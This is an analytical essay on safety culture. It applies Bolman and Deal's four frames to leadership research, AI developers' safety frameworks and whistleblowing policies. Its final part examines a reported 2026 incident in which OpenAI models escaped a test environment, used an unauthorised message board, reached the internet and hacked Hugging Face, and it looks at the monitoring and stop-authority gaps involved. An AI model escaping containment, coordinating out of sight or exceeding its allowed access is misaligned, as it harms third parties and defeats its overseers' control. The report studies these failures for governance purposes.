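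*Academic Department Chairs' Self-Perceived Utilization of Bolman and Deal's Four-Frame Theoretical Model* (Clark and Lindahl, 2014) quotes Bolman on the version of the questionnaire that leaders fill in about themselves. He wrote that its "reliability is high but the validity is not so high", meaning that the questions give consistent results but may not measure what they are meant to measure.

The wording of the statements suggests that the version for colleagues has a similar problem. One structural statement is that the leader thinks clearly and logically, and a human resource one is that the leader listens well. A symbolic statement is that the leader "is highly charismatic", and a political one is that the leader has "exceptional ability to mobilize people and resources to get things done". These compliments show how good a respondent thinks the boss is at various things, whereas a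 frame, in Bolman and Deal's books, is a mental model through which someone sees an organisation. A manager who saw every problem as a power struggle but was very bad at winning them would get a low political score.

The wording may also explain some of the 1991 results. Many people would say that charisma is part of being a leader and that having clear procedures is part of being a manager. If so, charisma may predict a high rating as a leader simply because respondents are using the word "leader" in its ordinary sense.

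### What college presidents said

Interviews avoid some of these problems. Bensimon (1989), in *The Meaning of "Good Presidential Leadership"*, analyzed how 32 college presidents answered when asked to define good presidential leadership. She used a version of the model adapted for universities, in which the structural frame becomes "bureaucratic" and the human resource frame "collegial". She coded each reference to an element of a frame, then grouped the presidents by whether their theories of leadership used one frame, two frames or more.

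*A Study On Leadership and Management Effectiveness Based on a Multi-Frame Model* (Shin and Choo, 2011) summarises her results. Over a third of the presidents used a single frame, and one in four used three or more. Other people considered the multi-frame presidents more effective. Presidents who used only the structural frame were especially likely to have a reputation for being ineffective.

Her work supports Bolman and Deal better than a questionnaire could, because she measured presidents' frames from what they said rather than from how much somebody admired them. But the single-frame presidents tended to have less experience. Experience could make presidents both better at the job and more aware of its complications, in which case teaching new presidents the four frames would not give them what the experienced ones had.

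Bensimon was also coding what the presidents said they believed about leadership. In Schein's terms these are stated values, which may differ from the assumptions a president acts on. Her own findings give some reason to suspect a gap, since presidents thought they used more frames than their colleagues observed, and only half of those who considered themselves symbolic leaders came across that way to others.

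### Physiotherapists, aviation teachers and railway staff

*Physiotherapy managers' perceptions of their leadership effectiveness* reports a survey in which physiotherapy managers in Ireland rated themselves. Of 73 managers, 45 replied. The human resource frame was the most common, at 61 per cent, and the political frame the least, at 9 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of respondents used one frame or none. Those who used more frames gave themselves higher ratings, both as managers (p = 0.048) and as leaders (p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were really no link. The result for their ratings as managers only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

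People who think well of themselves tend to score high on both halves of such a survey. In Clark and Lindahl's study of university department chairs, 37 of 45 placed themselves in the top fifth of leaders they had known, and nobody chose the bottom two fifths. Answers bunched this closely are of little use for telling good leaders from bad ones.

In *Leadership Effectiveness of Collegiate Aviation Program Leaders*, Phillips and Baron asked subordinates instead. They sent the questionnaire to 878 teachers and other staff on aviation programmes at about 100 American colleges and universities, and 226 returned usable answers. They counted a leader as using a frame if the leader's average score on that frame's eight statements was at least 4 ("often").

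| Frames the leader used | Responses | Average effectiveness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 2.55 |
| One | 33 | 3.79 |
| Two | 24 | 4.42 |
| Three or four | 77 | 4.61 |

Which frame a leader used most made no significant difference, but the comparison included only ten mainly political leaders and nine mainly symbolic ones, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The number of frames a leader used mattered a great deal. A calculation from Phillips and Baron's figures shows that the division into these four groups accounts for 58 per cent of the variation in effectiveness ratings.

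That is suspiciously large for a single feature of how someone leads. The top row also shows two-fifths of the leaders using no frames at all, which is impossible on Bolman and Deal's account because everyone sees an organisation through some frame. A score of "none" makes sense only if it means the respondent thought little of the leader.

The analysis also overstates the sample size by treating each of the 226 responses as a separate leader. If each of the roughly 100 institutions has one person in charge of aviation, many of the responses must describe the same people. Even taken at face value, the results do not favour using all four frames, because leaders who used three or four did not score significantly higher than those who used two.

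Shin and Choo's own survey was larger, with 488 questionnaires from staff at five South Korean public railway enterprises. The staff described their bosses using 16 of the 32 statements. After allowing for sex, job type, rank and employer, Shin and Choo found that bosses who used more frames were more respected by subordinates, were more recognised as real leaders, met more of their unit's goals and had more satisfied staff. The standardised coefficients for these results ranged from 0.54 to 0.65, where 0 means no link and about 1 means a very strong one. The coefficient for the speed of the boss's promotion was only 0.30.

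### When one person answers both questions

In the surveys of physiotherapists, aviation staff and railway workers, the same person described the leader's behaviour and judged the leader's success. This can produce what psychologists call a *halo effect*. Someone who likes the boss will tend to say that the boss is logical, caring, shrewd, inspiring and effective, while someone who dislikes the boss will deny all five. The number of frames a leader is said to use will then predict the leader's rated effectiveness very well, even if using more frames doesn't make leaders more effective.

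The Korean results are consistent with a halo effect. The links were strongest for matters of opinion, such as respect, and weakest for promotion speed, which is more factual, although subordinates reported that too. But the link to promotion speed could also be weak because promotion depends on seniority or on people the subordinates never meet, and Shin and Choo suggest that promotion works by a different mechanism.

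Researchers could reduce the problem by asking half of a leader's staff about behaviour and the other half about effectiveness. If the two were still linked, one person's general impression of the leader could not explain it. But the leader's reputation could still influence both sets of answers, so a measure of success that does not rely on opinion would be better.

### Success that does not depend on opinion

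Shin and Choo summarise one study that comes closer to this. Wimpelberg (1987) compared nine pairs of school principals, each with one principal from a more effective school and one from a less effective school. Principals of the less effective schools relied almost entirely on the structural frame, while those of the more effective schools used several frames. When discussing hiring, principals of the less effective schools described the standard procedure for filling a vacancy, while the others talked about "playing the system" to get the teachers they needed.

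This study measured the school's success rather than opinions about its principal, which is an improvement. But with only nine pairs, a few unusual schools could produce the pattern. Causation could also run in the other direction, if education authorities hold the principals of struggling schools more tightly to the rules.

*Presidential administrative teams' leadership styles at public universities in Illinois*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, found that the frames present in a university's senior team did not predict its effectiveness, measured by student enrolment and the allocation of state funds. A team with only three frames was as effective as teams with all four. This is the clearest negative result, but it is not decisive. Illinois has only about a dozen public universities, too few to reveal a modest effect, and their enrolment and funding also depend on population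 and state politics.

The evidence that more frames are better is also less consistent than the aviation results suggest. In a nursing dissertation by Mosser (2000), which Shin and Choo describe, teaching staff were most disengaged under department heads who used no frames. Disengagement was next highest under heads who used three frames, then one, and lowest under those who used two.

None of these outcomes measures safety. Railways keep accident records, but Shin and Choo compared frames with satisfaction and promotion. The aviation study concerned people who run college programmes, and its single question on effectiveness did not mention safety. These researchers also did not follow any new practice through a change of leader or a tight deadline, which would be necessary to show that it lasts.

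A good reputation could even be misleading about safety. The operators at Chernobyl had won an award for the electricity they delivered, and their managers might have scored very well in a survey of effectiveness taken shortly before the accident. A manager who delays a profitable project because a test is incomplete may look ineffective to everyone waiting for it.

### Does seeing more lead to doing more?

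The frames may help managers notice more, but Palmer and Dunford (1996) argue in *Reframing and organizational action* that advocates have simply assumed that a manager who reframes a problem will be able to act on the new view and that the action will succeed. They discuss four limits.

The first is cognitive. It is uncertain whether reframing comes naturally to people or whether it can be taught. Vuori also reports a worry that juggling several frames could make a leader's thinking too complicated to be useful. Against this, Vuori cites a survey that the same two researchers had published a year earlier, in which participants still believed, two years after learning to use the frames, that the training had helped their leadership. This suggests that people remember and like the frames, but it doesn't show that their staff or their results benefited. People who have put effort into a course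 may also be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

One frame may also dominate an organisation so thoroughly that staff lack the language to describe a problem in any other way. Vuori similarly suggests that an organisation's practices and procedures may narrow what its leaders can imagine and do. If so, the managers who most need a new frame are the least able to adopt one, and an outsider might have to introduce it.

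A third limit, in Palmer and Dunford's analysis, is that where reframing can happen depends partly on whether a situation calls for mental or physical action. Thinking differently may be most of the solution to a quarrel between colleagues, but someone who looks at the broken work stand in Reason's hangar through all four frames still has to get it repaired.

The last limit is that understanding a problem doesn't give someone the power to fix it. The branch manager in Arizona who reported fake accounts at Wells Fargo understood what was going on. He lacked the power to stop it, and his bosses had reasons not to. A better reading of the situation might have led him to look for allies first, but it would not have given him any.

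Reframing may also be counterproductive in some situations. The *Challenger* disaster is an example, though not one Palmer and Dunford use. According to testimony after the accident, a senior manager at Thiokol asked the company's head of engineering, who had opposed the launch, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The head of engineering then supported the launch. Looking at the same facts from another point of view, as advocates of reframing recommend, helped him abandon a sound objection. Bolman and Deal would reply that he swapped one narrow view for another and should have kept both. But the frames provide no way to decide which view should prevail when they conflict.

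Critics have also asked whether the four frames reflect a male idea of leadership. Vuori responds that researchers have found no difference in how men and women use the frames. This answers only part of the criticism, because if the frames left out something that women leaders do, a questionnaire based on them would not detect it.

### Frames that overlap

In a sound questionnaire, people should answer statements about the same frame more similarly than statements about different frames. Bolman and Deal used *factor analysis*, a statistical method that groups statements by how similarly people answer them. The groups matched the four frames.

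The Korean data fit the four frames less neatly. Four groups emerged, but Shin and Choo dropped two of their 16 statements because respondents put them with the wrong frame. Respondents treated a statement about setting measurable goals and holding people to account as symbolic, although Bolman and Deal regard these as structural. They put a statement about generating loyalty and enthusiasm, which was meant to be symbolic, with the human resource frame. Shin and Choo attributed this to misunderstandings of language. The statement about listening well stayed in the human resource group, although it was almost as closely related to the structural group.

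Some overlap between the frames is to be expected, because real events have several sides. When an airline pays its managers for punctual departures, the bonus is a rule, a motive, a source of conflict with the maintenance crew and a signal of what the company values. An investigator can put it under any or all of the four frames. This is harmless if the aim is to avoid missing something, but it is a problem if someone counts frames, as the surveys do, or claims that a project failed because it neglected one of them. Two investigators could count the same project differently, and either could adjust the count after learning how the project ended.

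The model can accommodate almost any result, because Bolman and Deal say that different situations call for different frames. In 1991, several frames seemed essential in universities, while the structural frame was the main one for managers in companies. If these results had been reversed, a supporter could have explained them just as easily.

### An aid to seeing

The model's defenders reply that these objections hold it to the wrong standard. Vuori places research on the frames in the *constructivist* tradition, in which researchers study how people interpret the world. *Positivists*, by contrast, look for general laws that allow predictions. On the constructivist view, researchers should judge the model by whether it gives insight into how leaders think, not by whether it can forecast who will succeed. To address the gap between thought and action, Vuori suggests drawing on the organisational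 theorist Karl Weick, who held that beliefs and actions shape each other, so there is no simple path from one to the other. She still calls the gap a critical issue on which every researcher who uses the model has to take a position.

The reply is reasonable, and it answers the complaint that the frames can explain anything. A checklist for a doctor's examination is useful even though it doesn't predict which illness a patient has. But someone who defends the model this way can no longer use it to forecast that a change will fail because it lacks a political or symbolic component, as Bolman and Deal do with their "iron law". They also can't cite favourable survey results while dismissing unfavourable ones as the wrong kind of research.

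Even the modest claim that the frames help people see more needs evidence that people who use them notice causes they would otherwise have missed. The surveys do not provide it, because they covered leaders' qualities and not what the leaders had noticed. Eddy's second attempt to change her doctoral programme is an example of someone seeing more after changing frames, but it is one person's account of her own success.

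Vuori recommends that researchers study how leaders make sense of their work by listening to them instead of using the questionnaire, which forces people to choose from categories somebody else has picked. This is close to Schein's advice to ask workers which rules they break and why. Without the political frame, an investigator in the hangar might not think to ask who gains when a flight leaves on time. But to learn whether anyone did gain, the investigator would still need to read the bonus rules and talk to the technicians.

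## How do AI developers describe their own safety culture?

AI developers' frontier safety frameworks are the best public evidence of how they see their own safety culture. Besides rules for testing models, these policies contain passages about who is responsible, who decides and what the company stands for. Readers can sort these passages using the four frames.

The latest documents differ in age and purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own method for managing the most serious risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced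 AI Scaling Framework* both date from April. Meta announced its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, followed its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) with a new document of the same title (2026).

### Sorting passages by frame

A passage belongs to the frame that best explains how it could make the company safer:

- **Structural:** it assigns a role, sets a procedure or creates a reporting line.
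- **Human resource:** it concerns what staff need in order to work safely, such as skills, time or freedom from fear.
- **Political:** it acknowledges that interests conflict, or gives someone the power to block or overrule others.
- **Symbolic:** it expresses a purpose or value without committing anyone to a particular action.

A passage gets two frames if it meets the tests for both. Purely technical passages, such as a description of a hacking test, get none. The companies do not use the frames, so this sorting is an interpretation, and another reader might sort some passages differently. Korean railway staff put even some of Bolman and Deal's own statements under the wrong frame. In the table, "RSO" stands for Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy.

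| Company | Passage | Frame | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "The CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" | Structural, political | Names two roles and gives them the last word |
| Anthropic | "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" | Political | Admits that safety work competes with other goals |
| Anthropic | "we will protect reporters from retaliation" | Human resource, political | Addresses fear and limits managers' power |
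| OpenAI | "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations" | Structural, political | Sets out a procedure and who can overrule whom |
| OpenAI | "screened and subject to regular training" | Structural, human resource | Controls staff and teaches them |
| OpenAI | "We build for safety at every step" | Symbolic | States a value |
| Google DeepMind | "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" | Structural | Describes how responsibilities are divided |
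| Google DeepMind | "balancing safety with innovation" | Political | Treats safety as one of two competing goals |
| Meta | "We will review it at least annually" | Structural | Sets a procedure |
| Meta | "as our AI becomes more capable, our protections keep pace" | Symbolic | Expresses an aspiration |
| xAI | "to help us all to better understand the universe" | Symbolic | States a mission |

The documents emphasize structure. Each of the eight governance measures Anthropic lists creates a role, rule, report or review. Only two, on reporting violations and on employment contracts, also protect individual employees. The responsibility section of OpenAI's governance framework mostly identifies which legal entity answers to which regulator. Google DeepMind covers governance in one paragraph about reviews and escalation procedures.

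Some of this lean comes from the format, because a policy consists largely of rules and OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy laws. The lean does not show that these companies neglect their people or have no shared values. A framework can still include a passage on culture. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a heading on promoting "a healthy risk culture". METR drew the template mainly from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. OpenAI's governance framework, its public summary under the same code, has no such section.

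The human resource frame is the hardest to find. OpenAI's passage on screening and training is about "insider threats", so it presents employees mainly as a possible danger. The clearest account of working conditions is in the change log of Anthropic's policy. In 2024 the company extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The new rule could be read as a relaxation of standards, and the explanation as relief for an overworked team. Both readings could be right, and an auditor would have to ask the evaluators whether they used the extra time for better tests.

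In passages that fit the political frame, developers write more frankly about rival companies than about rival departments. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind maintains that some of its measures would protect society only if every relevant organisation adopted them. Anthropic's remark about commercial priorities is unusual because it concerns politics within the company. It appears in a passage on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals, where Anthropic adds that such work sometimes requires "sacrifices" from several parts of the organisation.

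The symbolic passages give little guidance in a hard decision. An xAI manager could defend an early release because it would help people understand the universe, and a colleague could defend a delay for the same reason. Medtronic's ceremonies meant something because its chief executive gave up a senior manager to uphold the value they celebrated. An outsider can't tell whether a mission statement affects anything until the company makes a comparable decision to uphold it.

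### When safety and product teams disagree

If a product team wants to release a model tomorrow and the safety team wants another week of tests, an analyst using the political frame would ask who would win.

At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide which safeguards a model needs. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leaders can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework forbids the release of a model with "High" capabilities, such as the ability to give novices real help in making known biological weapons, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But the leaders who want to launch the product can also reject the group's advice on which safeguards would be sufficient, so the group cannot veto a release.

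The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include approving relevant deployment decisions. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, an overall assessment of its models, and the chief executive and the officer make the final judgement on it together. This appears to let either of them withhold approval. However, Anthropic gives no rule for settling a disagreement between them, and its policy does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the officer has less power to withhold approval than the policy suggests.

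The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. The strongest check therefore applies to the argument that a company under commercial pressure would find most convenient.

Outsiders cannot tell who would win a dispute at Google DeepMind, because its framework refers to "the appropriate governance function" and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

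OpenAI's rule is easy to understand, but that doesn't necessarily make it safe, because it lets leaders overrule their safety advisers. Google DeepMind's paragraph is vague, and its safety staff may have more influence in practice than it suggests. When a company names a decision-maker, colleagues, directors and journalists know whom to question if something goes wrong.

### How Anthropic's speak-up channel works

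The Wells Fargo branch manager lost his job for gathering evidence that the ethics hotline's staff had asked for. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its speak-up channel, so readers can check whether something similar could happen there.

Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy covers suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic wrote the first published version for employees and board members, but AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, analysed it and concluded that research partners and outside evaluators also seemed able to use it. Anonymous reports go through a tool from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems. Illegal conduct and other misconduct mostly fall under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published at the time. Anthropic introduced a revised version of the RSP noncompliance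 policy internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

An engineer at Anthropic might discover that a monitoring system described in a Risk Report has been off for a month. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the report or to track and disclose noteworthy departures from it, so the outage alone might not be a violation. If nobody recorded it, the engineer would have something to report. She could first ask about it informally, then file a report, with or without her name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. If her report were about the officer's own conduct, the recipients would have to include a board member.

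Anthropic would have to investigate a report promptly, correct the problem if the report proved true, and document what it found. The board receives quarterly updates on reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It hears promptly about any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk, and Anthropic may also inform the public. The company promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, in ways that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

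On paper, this is much better than what the Wells Fargo manager had. The engineer can choose who receives her report, the company is responsible for investigating it, and regular board updates make it harder for one executive to suppress a complaint.

The Responsible Scaling Policy's rule about involving a board member also applies only to complaints about the officer. It has no equivalent for the chief executive, who shares the most important decisions, though the separate reporting policy could fill that gap. More fundamentally, the channel covers only violations. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public goals, not "hard commitments", so missing one isn't automatically a violation. An engineer who thought a permitted release was dangerous would have no noncompliance to report. She could object in a meeting or speak publicly, but the investigation and the update to the board might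 never happen.

A channel also depends on what employees can notice. Until July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. The current policy requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, while everyone else with ordinary clearance sees a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to circulate more widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable security measure, but it means fewer people can compare the full report with what they see at work.

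OpenAI's governance framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company might detect a safety incident, along with customer support tickets and press reports. Treating employees as a source of information is useful, but whether they provide any depends on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

### Twelve frameworks scored

The table of passages gives examples but doesn't measure how complete the frameworks are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for twelve developers. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates AI companies. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four groups covering how developers identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the whole process. They published a score for each company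 on each criterion, 780 in all, with their reasoning, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent. That is three times the median, so much of what is missing from one framework already exists in another.

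Governance had the largest gap, with a median of 20 per cent against a best available score of 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can copy governance from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks don't yet exist. If they are right, weak governance is harder to excuse than weak risk analysis. Most developers gave no sign of having an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent each. The median was zero. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

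The governance criteria also cover risk culture, decision-making, audit and board oversight, among other subjects. The scores measure only what a company wrote in one document, so a developer could have an excellent hotline and get no credit because it described the hotline in a staff handbook instead. A low governance score therefore strongly suggests that a framework leaves things out, but it is only weak evidence that the company is badly run.

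Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use discretionary phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. In its later governance framework, for example, OpenAI promises to investigate the root cause of a safety incident but says only that it "may" hold a retrospective to record what it learned. Some flexibility makes sense when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. Companies also have a legal reason to keep their wording flexible, since California can fine a developer for violating its own framework.

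The researchers acknowledge three limitations. A documented commitment may not match what a company does, the scores reflect whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and scoring involves judgement. The scores also depend on the criteria, which come from practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades and many accidents. A score of 18 per cent shows how far AI companies' documents are from that standard, but it does not mean that the companies manage only 18 per cent of their risks.

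### Rewrites since the study

Several of the scores are out of date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the safety policy versions that the twelve developers had published by late 2025. The twelve are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and the six companies below.

| Company | Framework in METR's list | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Complete rewrite in February 2026; four revisions by July |
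| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Additional governance framework in May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1 in April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | New version and new name in April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | New version in February 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | New framework in December 2025; another version in June 2026 |

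In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also replacing its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework to a new model. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom lists no replacement among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November.

Rewriting a safety framework can raise its score without making anyone safer. For example, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added a governance paragraph that names no decision-maker. A study that checks whether commitments are present might give the paragraph some credit, but it would not tell an employee in a dispute whom to approach.

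Small changes in wording can be hard to interpret too. In its old framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company couldn't reduce the danger. In the corresponding sentence of the new version, Meta promises only to implement a set of measures listed elsewhere. Those measures may still include a halt, so the sentence alone doesn't prove that Meta weakened its position. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish change logs with reasons, because without them outsiders struggle to tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Anthropic gives reasons for many changes in its log, while Google DeepMind mostly lists what changed. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for material changes to its governance framework within 30 days.

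Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) aims to be "flexible and durable", and the company expects to revise it significantly over time. Such a document could last for many years while its protections grew or shrank. An observer would have to track particular commitments across versions to judge durability.

### Independent ratings

The more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies' conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic again earned the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the French developer Mistral received failing grades,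 with Mistral in last place.

Meta rose in the ranking a few months after it rewrote its framework, and the rewrite may have contributed. But xAI also adopted a new framework in December 2025, and its ranking fell. Better documents are evidently not enough to improve a rating, although xAI's June version may have appeared too late to count.

The index and the SaferAI study both put Anthropic ahead, but their findings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute attributes Anthropic's lead partly to its transparency and its established safety framework, and SaferAI scored that same framework. Companies that publish more give assessors more to reward. Transparency is valuable because it lets outsiders catch broken promises, but a high rank for transparency is little evidence of what happens in a meeting when a launch is at stake.

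### What companies write and what they do

One reason to distrust a framework as a description of a company is that the company's structure can change while the document stays the same. OpenAI's governance framework includes the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose updates to it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The framework doesn't settle the matter, because the title could remain after the staff and authority behind it had gone. It is also possible that the team survived a reorganisation that looked from outside like its end. An investigator would need to know how many people do the work now, whom they report to and whether decision-makers still listen to them before a release.

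Companies sometimes disclose their own safety lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Publishing them is a sign of what Reason calls a reporting culture. The missing techniques are harder to detect than the delay and more troubling, because a test that fails to bring out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe.

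Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. In the case of Reason's hangar, such a reviewer would catch a skipped inspection but might well approve one that a technician had done with a flashlight.

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders look more closely. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They work on site in a secure environment, under rules that provide for discussions with employees and cover how to resolve disputes, disclose conflicts of interest and publish results. The pilot assesses AI systems rather than culture, but the evaluators could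 also use these discussions to ask, as Schein recommends, which safety rules employees break and why.

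## What do the four frames show about OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard this as the first real case of a developer losing control of its AI, though the immediate damage was limited.

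The weeks before the breach reveal more about OpenAI's safety culture than the breach itself. Staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Most of these dates come from it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees a model using an unauthorised message board, and models reaching the internet against the rules |
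| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that models have compromised an internal service. They take it offline and close the routes they know about |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8–13 July | The models reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face |
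| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach and tells Hugging Face. It informs the public the next day |

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand the significance of the models' messages to one another. Yet the responders of 27 June had already linked the message board to the evaluation. OpenAI has not explained whether nobody told the leaders about this link, or somebody did and they thought it unimportant. Better reporting lines would solve the first problem but not the second. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post summarising the technical report, omits the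 27 June decision.

Outside investigators have not filled the gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their 91-page analysis therefore begins after all three warnings. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*).

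Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Security staff deal with many alerts, and outsiders don't know how many of that spring's strange events turned out to be harmless.

Much of the remaining evidence about the people involved comes from former employees and journalists' anonymous sources. Neither these sources nor OpenAI use Bolman and Deal's model, so the diagnosis below is an interpretation of their accounts.

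### Structural frame: monitoring and the authority to stop

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a problem, and flags signs of misconduct. The software covered many training runs and most of the coding that models did inside the company. But OpenAI acknowledges that the software "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

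OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, but it doesn't explain why there was no monitor, which would only have watched. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitoring techniques while studying the incident, so the monitors it had in June might not have done as well.

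Better detection would have solved only part of the problem. A tool raised the alert on 27 June and responders correctly identified the source, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that the rules were unclear in June and that the on-call staff probably had to rely on their own judgement.

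Under one new rule, responders to the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof, because on 27 June continuing was apparently the default, and anyone who wanted to stop the run would have had to argue for it.

OpenAI's written policies also focus on model releases. Its May governance framework largely covers models used outside the company, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The main model in the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The older Preparedness Framework covers models used internally, but it did not prevent the evaluations from restarting on 7 July.

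That framework was also out of date. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for models with "Critical" capabilities, its highest category, before any model reached that level. In August it found that its next major model, Astra, might have Critical hacking capabilities, and the framework still had no safeguards for that level. The company paused some of Astra's training and testing, which was more cautious than the framework required, but its staff had to work out the precautions at the last minute.

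### Human resource frame: time and expertise

Two employees had warned OpenAI's top executives about monitoring months before the breach, according to a *New York Times* investigation (opening reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). In emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, who remain anonymous, say the company added no new security measures.

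This is the strongest evidence of pressure to ship, because the employees were worried about the same kind of gap that OpenAI later found. It does not show that the on-call staff felt that pressure on 27 June, since they may never have heard of the emails. But employees who get an answer like the one the executives gave can learn that asking for a slower test is pointless, and so may colleagues who hear about it.

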